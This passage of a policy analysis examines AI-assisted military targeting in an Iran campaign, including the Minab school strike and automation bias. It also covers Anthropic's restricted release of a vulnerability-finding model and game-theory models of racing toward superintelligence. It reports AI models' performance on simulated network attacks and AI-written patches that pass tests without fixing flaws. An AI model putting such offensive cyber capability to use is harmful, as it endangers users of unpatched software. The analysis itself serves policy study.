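Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to the target list, and nobody outside the programme can say which model influenced which strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement for a lawsuit against xAI that the company's Grok model had also contributed to work in Maven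 that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours (quoted in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

The pace is better documented. Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Just Security, the 1,000 targets of the first day were ten times as many as the military could have processed before Maven. That is one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so each target probably got more than 86 seconds of attention, but the military has not published how much.

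American doctrine requires officers to identify a target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Software can speed up much of the preparation, but it can't shorten the time a lawyer needs to read a file and ask a question about it unless the lawyer reads less carefully.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 26 staff among the dead, and say 95 people were wounded. Other reports put the death toll as high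 as 175.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, although Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had also concluded that the missiles were American. Officials told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was probably to blame.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 new walls separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported similar findings, including the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems.

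Bloomberg's sources said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The software had also reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike.

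Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. It later added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for errors people have missed.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The Associated Press (2026) noted after more than 120 days that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Most claims about AI's part in the strike therefore rest on anonymous sources.

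| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The US military used AI to help select targets in Iran | Established: public statement by Central Command's commander, sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief |
| American missiles hit the school | Established: UN mission's finding, supported by officials' accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry |
| The strike was a war crime | UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" it; no court has ruled |
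| Outdated records listed the school as military | Strong: anonymous officials, in several separate news investigations |
| Maven recommended the site | Alleged: Bloomberg's anonymous sources |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Alleged: Bloomberg's anonymous sources |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Alleged: news reports that Just Security cites |
| Software ordered or carried out the strike by itself | No evidence |

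### Did AI make the mistake more likely?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the school strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry also concluded in August that the evidence pointed to old intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Bloomberg's findings, published a month later, are compatible with these accounts, because a person can fail to correct a record and a machine can then pass it on to people who assume the machine has checked it.

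The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after planners picked the wrong building and their databases did not show the embassy's location. A slower process in 2026 might also have led to the strike on the school, because the wrong label had gone uncorrected for years.

But Central Command had removed much of what might have caught the error. A specialist assigned to look for schools would have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch and playground markings. In a Guardian article quoted by Small Wars Journal, Baker blames people who failed to update a database, and others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". On the available evidence, AI probably did not create the error, but it helped the military act on more records than its remaining staff could check.

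Software that compares old records with recent images could find thousands of outdated entries that no analyst has time to review, so Minab is not a simple argument against AI either. Palantir's new functions seem designed to do this. Staff had assumed Maven already did something similar, but a realistic test with a few deliberately outdated records would have shown them that it didn't.

### Automation bias

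Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It can weaken human approval, the main safeguard on decision-support systems, because a person who nearly always agrees with the software adds little protection.

Patriot air defence batteries showed the danger in 2003, when they shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew. Patriot did one job and had been tested for decades. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the crews could not check the system's reports in conditions it was not built for.

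In a more recent case, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military's Lavender system marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about one in ten of them, which would mean some 3,700 people, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If the 20-second figure is right, reviewers had time to do little more than read a name and a few details.

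Experiments suggest that the bias depends on what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public taking a survey, so the results may not apply to trained officers. Still, a policy that quickly gives AI to three million people will produce many users who know only a little about it.

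An example with invented numbers shows why speed makes the problem worse. Suppose 5% of the targets that software proposes are mistakes. With 100 proposals, there are five mistakes, and careful reviewers who catch four let one through. With 1,000 proposals, there are 50. If hurried reviewers catch only one in ten, 45 get through, so ten times as many proposals lead to 45 times as many mistaken strikes.

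Nobody knows how accurate Maven has been in Iran. The latest public comparison dates from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven's accuracy on tanks fell to 30% in snow. Maven has changed a great deal since then and may now do better than people. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon has no independent way to measure this and relies largely on tests that its suppliers provide.

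### The case for speed

Old procedures did block useful systems. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, officials must certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. The companies that make frontier models replace them every few months, so a version may be obsolete by the time officials approve it. In a mid-2026 survey, no decision-makers reported getting this approval in under six months. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers Hegseth removed should have gone long ago.

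Delay can also lead to deaths. If Maven finds a missile launcher an hour sooner, American aircraft may destroy it before it fires at a base or a city. Faster analysis could also give officers more time to look for civilians, although most of the people best trained to do that at Central Command were gone. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for being slow to buy new technology and to apply the lessons of modern battlefields to its training and doctrine.

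Supporters of fast deployment also say that a military learns by using a system. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years". The Iran campaign partly supports this, because Palantir improved Maven after Minab. But the military might have found the same weakness in an exercise, without killing anyone.

The campaign provides little evidence about the danger of falling behind China, because Iran was a much weaker opponent and there is no sign that its AI forced the Americans to hurry. The pace came from an order, given in the last days of February, for a very large opening assault. An American commander in a war over Taiwan, however, might have only hours to act. The campaign still shows how the Pentagon's safeguards worked when its own leaders chose the pace.

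### Can haste slow adoption down?

Kane and Chaudhry's main objection is that the strategy will defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. The two writers think military advantage depends more on how widely an army uses AI than on who fields the best model first. By this reasoning, testing speeds up adoption, because commanders are more willing to use a system that has passed a test they respect.

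The evidence from Iran only partly fits this. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much and used it despite the lack of testing. Distrust may come later, after a widely known failure, as Flournoy feared in 2023. An army could therefore rely on a system it does not understand, then reject one that has since improved.

Kane and Chaudhry would separate two kinds of review that the Pentagon often treats as the same kind of delay. Security certification tests whether software endangers the network it runs on. They would speed this up by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the system continuously. Capability testing checks whether the software does what its maker claims, and they would not relax it for anything involved in targeting. Independent laboratories would compare each new version with human analysts on the same classified data, and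 would also observe how closely operators check the software's suggestions when working at wartime speed.

They claim none of this would slow the pace-setting projects, which is a little optimistic, because a test that a model can fail will sometimes delay it. But if the delay applied only to targeting, most of the Pentagon's staff could still have new models within a month.

The Pentagon also missed the strategy's deadline for the pace-setting projects to give their first demonstrations, which Hegseth wanted within six months, by early July 2026. By mid-August it had said nothing about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry blame problems that no waiver can fix, such as security clearances that take most of a year and a shortage of machine-learning engineers. Officials measure success by speed but have not explained the delay, so it is hard to know whether Kane and Chaudhry are right. Either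 way, removing requirements did not deliver the demonstrations on time.

### Guardrails in the 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and in 2026 several senators tried to use it to regulate military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June with Republican support. Liang reports that the draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but required that people be able to supervise the systems and shut them down. It also required records of how systems select targets and a central register of failures and near misses, and it barred AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

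The draft would also turn the reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, which would put them outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. It would give the main testing job to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does little to regulate a system like Maven that recommends targets to people. A House of Representatives plan addressed this gap more directly. It would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Overall, though, the House bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

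Most of these proposals depend on human judgement, but a person probably did approve the strike in Minab. Retired general David Petraeus believes so, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. A rule that only requires human approval would not have saved the school. Just Security notes that none of the senators' bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. Two of the separate bills contained stronger tests. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that an AI system involved in using force makes no more errors than trained people, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present.

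The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the House and Senate bills on 8 December. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on the operational test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on regional test centres. It sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). It does not bind the Pentagon until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

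Even a law may not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the previous year's act. The act authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for them. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

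## Restricted release of AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, so that they could fix the flaws in it before anyone else had a comparable tool. This restricted release tests the fifth premise of the inaction argument, that no third option does better than holding back or deploying.

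### Why defenders need to go first

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading other people's files. Whoever finds one can use it to break in or report it to the program's maintainers, who write a correction called a patch. The search is much the same either way, so a model that is good at it helps both attackers and defenders.

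After finding a flaw, attackers and defenders have different work to do. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender needs exploitation mainly to prove that a flaw is real. The defender then has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. That can take months, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not yet patched.

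If both sides get a powerful model on the same day, attackers can start using it while defenders are still writing patches. A head start gives defenders time to remove flaws before attackers look for them, but it helps only if they find and fix a flaw, and get users to install the patch, before it ends. In the longer run, easier searching may favour defenders, because developers can check a program before they release it. The dangerous period comes before that, while old software is still full of flaws that a new model can find.

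### Who got Mythos

In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic still put Opus 4.6 on sale, but it restricted the newer Mythos Preview because that model was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws.

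Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the company's programme for giving out access to the model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

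Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon, warning in its launch statement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). From this first premise of the inaction argument, Anthropic drew a narrower conclusion than the Pentagon did in its January memo. It hurried to deploy the model to defenders but kept it from everyone else, because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary.

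Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements first. It also forecasts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### Thousands of flaws and a shortage of patches

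Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Epoch AI checked public records for 21 well-known organisations and found that the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But the partners were also spending far more on searching than before, partly with Anthropic's credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

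Companies can patch their own software quickly. The results were much worse for open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic has scanned these projects itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. The table compares its count for 22 May with the count it gave on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied part of the May count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

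| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that it normally allows before publishing a flaw, it had probably missed some patches in its count, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for the flaws it had reported by May, so the first explanation no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November.

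Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), based on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

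The two counts almost agree on how many flaws Anthropic reported but differ on how many of them maintainers fixed. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is therefore the better estimate of repairs. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in a dramatic story. Even by the larger count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

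Some of the reports did not warrant a patch. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of them, but that rate includes real flaws that somebody had already reported. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, looked at 34 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. He rejected 19, rated six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. Experts have audited curl for years, so it has few easy flaws left and a larger share of false alarms is expected. But every false alarm takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch.

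Since October, maintainers have been able to ask for a scan and check the results themselves. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted all their reports at once, which moves the backlog from Anthropic to the projects.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to solve the problem. Researchers at the password company 1Password gave two frontier models six serious and complicated flaws to repair. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports that the models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Skilled engineers who know the code can catch this, but they are in short supply. Companies repairing their own code have done better. By Anthropic's count, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to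 patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### More flaws on record, and more attacks

By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published worldwide that year. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

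1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, and the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. Even at a steady percentage, defenders therefore have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, hidden among twice as many that nobody attacks. However, most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and somebody can fix a flaw once it is recorded.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could trace to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. Attackers may also have exploited so few because Anthropic normally keeps the details private until maintainers have had time to patch. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had been able to use Mythos themselves.

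### How long the head start lasted

The first rival to Mythos appeared within weeks. On 30 April Willison noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. Anyone could already buy access to GPT-5.5. The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a smaller, cheaper model could also match Mythos if its user gave it more guidance.

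The comparison turned out to have used an early version of Mythos Preview. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting software flaws, and estimated that the version partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

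Schneier's case is stronger on finding flaws, where Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos had a large lead. This makes the restriction look more sensible, because it withheld a model whose lead was greatest in the skill attackers need most. Defenders outside the programme could still search their code with models already on sale. They mainly missed out on a tool that raised fewer false alarms and identified urgent flaws more accurately.

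Open-weight models set a firmer limit on the head start. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer then can't block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests on which leading American models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as capable as the version of Mythos that Anthropic had introduced in June.

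On the easiest of the new simulations, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference means little. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful Kimi attack costs about $42.

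Defenders thus had about three weeks before a weaker but broadly similar model was on general sale, and about seven months before anyone could download a model of this class. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so seven months is a fair estimate of the longer head start. That was enough time for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but too little for most of the open-source projects Anthropic had contacted.

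Restricting access also makes distillation harder, since fewer people can collect a model's answers, but it didn't keep Moonshot from catching up. Withholding Mythos completely wouldn't have stopped Moonshot either. GPT-5.5 and Kimi would probably have arrived at about the same time, and the partners would have had months less to repair flaws. The effect of a general release in April is harder to judge, because it would have depended on safeguards that Anthropic said it had not yet built.

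The institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such a head start is therefore temporary and has to be repeated with each new generation of models. Two newer OpenAI models have already completed a simulation that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to complete, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

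### Moonshot removes hacking material

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to reduce misuse. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

Anthropic left the ability in its model and controlled who could use it, while Moonshot tried to remove some of the ability and then released the model to everyone. For an open-weight developer, removing the ability has an advantage over training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because users can strip refusals from a downloaded model but cannot restore missing knowledge without finding the material and training the model on it. Moonshot does not seem to have relied on refusals at all. Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, though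 it failed some, and the testers needed no tricks or modifications to make it try.

The removal had a limited effect, probably because hacking skill now comes largely from general skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and the ability to work alone for longer. A developer who wants a model that writes excellent software can end up with one that is good at hacking, even after leaving out the hacking manuals.

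Moonshot's decision is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers will accept no limits. The company gave up nearly ten points on a test that competitors use to compare models, though no treaty required it to. But the decision supports the first premise of the inaction argument, because even with the limit, a Chinese model had by autumn reached the level American models were at in June. An American company that had relied on Chinese restraint for protection would still have needed to patch its customers' software.

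### The defenders left out

All the launch partners were based in the United States, and most were very large. Anthropic could defend this choice by pointing out that a patch in Windows or Firefox protects users everywhere, including those at a small clinic. But the clinic may also run software that only a local supplier maintains, and that supplier had no access to Mythos. Once similar models spread, attackers can use them to search the supplier's code for flaws, which its own developers had no such tool to find. This leaves the supplier worse off than the partners, and perhaps worse off than it would have been after a general release with good safeguards.

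In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that outsiders had to trust claims they could not check. The ledger partly addresses this objection by listing, for each flaw, a code computed from the private details. When Anthropic later reveals those details, anyone can use the code to confirm that they have not been changed. The code does not show that the flaw was serious, however, and Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

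Governments can make the distribution less equal. Days after Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries, the United States used export controls to make the company bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Anthropic later restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign power company that had planned its repairs around the model could do nothing about this. The National Security Agency, which also looks for openings in foreign networks, kept its access while the Pentagon was banning Anthropic's products. Foreign governments therefore have some reason to see a restricted release as an American advantage, whatever the developer intends, and to want a model of their own.

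In August Anthropic began to widen access without handing over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. Business customers can use one of these tools to scan code they own, and a person must approve every patch. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects. By then it had released Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks work useful for both attack and defence.

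A local software supplier can get much of the benefit this way without being able to ask for an attack. But it had to wait more than four months for the tools, and less than three months after they appeared, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

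## What formal models say about staying out of a race

Mythos mainly endangered people who used software with unpatched flaws. Superintelligence could endanger everyone, because if its developers lost control of it, the country that built it might suffer as much as its rivals. A state could then be ruined by such a system whether it won the race or stayed out of it.

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when a state should race rivals that are advancing in AI. Their models fit AGI and superintelligence much better than drones or targeting software, whose failures mostly harm people near the target.

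### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

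Enmity measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and drop nearly all their precautions.

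The table shows the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because a team that hates losing will give up more safety to win. Extra teams also usually raise the risk, because a team's shortcuts cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each of five equal teams expects to win a fifth of the time, so each sees little danger in its own shortcuts.

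Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. This supports Anthropic's argument that a comfortable lead leaves time for care, although a country may have to race to get one.

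Extra teams can lower the risk in one exceptional case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The result on information complicates arms control, since inspectors who check that both sides have paused might also reveal how close the two sides are. Inspectors who reported only whether a forbidden project exists would be safer. Katzke and Futerman describe an ideal inspection the same way, though their concern is that inspectors might learn military secrets.

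### How much danger a second racer adds

The teams in that model can choose how carefully to race but cannot stay out. A simple example adds that choice. Suppose a rival's win costs us 1, our own win gains us 1, and a catastrophe costs us 10. A rival racing alone causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15. If we stay out, our expected result is

0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × (−10) = −2.35

If we race with an even chance of winning, the possible gain of 1 and loss of 1 cancel out, so our expected payoff is −10 × P, where P is the probability of catastrophe when both sides race. Racing is therefore better than staying out unless P is above 0.235, which would mean our entry adds more than 8.5 percentage points to everyone's risk.

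The next table changes the cost of losing and the cost of catastrophe, and keeps the gain from winning at 1.

| Cost of a rival's win | Cost of catastrophe | Result of staying out | Racing is better if P is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2.35 | 23.5% |
| 5 | 10 | −5.75 | 46.9% |
| 1 | 2 | −1.15 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 100 | −15.85 | 15.85% |

Someone who greatly fears a rival's victory will accept a much more dangerous race. But if they think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing, they should stay out if entering adds even one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

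But if our entry adds nothing to the risk, racing is better however terrible the catastrophe would be, because we face the same danger either way and might win if we race. This is the strongest form of the inaction argument, and critics can't answer it just by describing how bad a catastrophe would be.

Supporters of responsible deployment might add that a careful entrant makes the race safer, but that depends on how much competition weakens each side's precautions. Suppose our system would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and the rival's 15%. If each side is equally likely to finish first and neither changes its precautions, our entering lowers the overall risk from 15% to 10%, so we should race. However, Armstrong and colleagues would expect both sides to cut their precautions once they were competing. If that raised our figure to 20% and the rival's to 30%, the overall risk would be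 25%, and we would do better to stay out.

### If the rival might stop

So far we have assumed that the rival races whatever we do. If it holds back and we do too, nobody builds the system and we get 0. If we race alone, with the same 15% risk, we get 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10, or −0.65. Holding back is therefore our best reply to a rival that holds back. If P is 0.20, racing is still our best reply to a rival that races, so the game is a stag hunt. If P is above 0.235, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

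*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a state should stop if its rival has already stopped. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the state should stop once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Under the post's rule, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good.

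The harm from losing does not affect this threshold, because we cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. But Ash was worried about a rival that builds the system in secret, and then the harm from losing matters a lot. In the worked example with P at 0.20, we should hold back if we are at least 35% sure that the rival is holding back too. If the harm to us from its winning were 5 instead of 1, we would need to be 77% sure.

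### Two papers that treat the danger as shared

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of AGI development. In the model, exactly one of them builds AGI. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from catastrophe.

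Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country 1.6 on average (20% of the difference between 10 and 2), before subtracting the shared harm from accelerating. If that harm is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is higher, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other keeps a normal pace, and the difficulty is getting both to start at that pace.

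In either case, a country does better to accelerate if its rival is accelerating. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' strategies would change if the second country's acceleration made a catastrophe more likely.

In another version of the model, both countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. A slower pace is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away, because a country that breaks an agreement has more to lose from retaliation. By this reasoning, governments would find it easier to agree early than when both expect AGI within months. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), including cumulative risks in the model could also create conditions for cooperation.

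In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.

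The table gives thresholds calculated from their formulas. A threshold of 1.6 means the state should pause if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| State's position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, more uncertain technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
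| Leader with an 88% chance at equal effort | Always | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance at equal effort | 3.6 | 16.4 |

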